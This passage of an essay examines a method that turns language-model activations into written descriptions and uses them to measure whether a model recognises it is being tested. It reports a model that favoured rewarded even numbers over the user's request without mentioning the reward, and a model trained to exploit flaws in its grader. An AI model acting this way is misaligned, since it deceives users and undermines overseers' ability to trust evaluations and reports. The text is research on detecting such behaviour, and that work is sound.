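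The 5 per cent figure is a weak standard. With only 50 coding sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. One flagged description out of 50 is enough to count a transcript as showing awareness, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would count about 5 per cent of transcripts that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the rates only for comparison. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

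Nobody can check the descriptions directly against what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions in ways that should make the model more or less likely to think it was being tested. The model's measured awareness of being tested was higher in evaluations than in real use. It rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

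These checks are sensible, but the verbaliser is a whole language model and might itself be inferring that the text looks like a test, using information that the original model had but drew no conclusion from. It would then report more awareness for evaluations than for realistic prompts, as the researchers found. It would also report more awareness when they added the direction for being tested, because it could then read that direction. Sutter and colleagues' complicated maps raise the same problem, since the tool may do some of the computation that we attribute to the model. The researchers accept that the verbaliser could do this in principle, but think it has less scope to do so because it receives only one token's activations.

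Evidence that the model uses the information in the description would help to rule that explanation out, and the researchers have some. In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated that it would be rewarded for even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbaliser's description, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change to the activations. So the description matched something that guided the model's choice. However, the effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the behaviour didn't seem to occur in the version of the model that the public can use.

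The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred over several tokens. To test whether the verbaliser was using a private code, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Each change made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

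The method can read a state without assigning it to a separate part of the model, but researchers still have to choose a token and a layer. The verbaliser writes its description from all the activations at that token and layer together, and the researchers can't tell which of them led to a particular phrase. In a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, descriptions from a layer just before the middle revealed this motive. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them.

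A list of such descriptions would resemble Chalmers's log, but it would be unreliable and wouldn't explain how the model gets from one entry to the next. The LessWrong post *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes training a similar pair of models on the difference between the input and output of a stack of layers. If that works, the pair would describe in words what the layers do together, not just what the model represents at one point.
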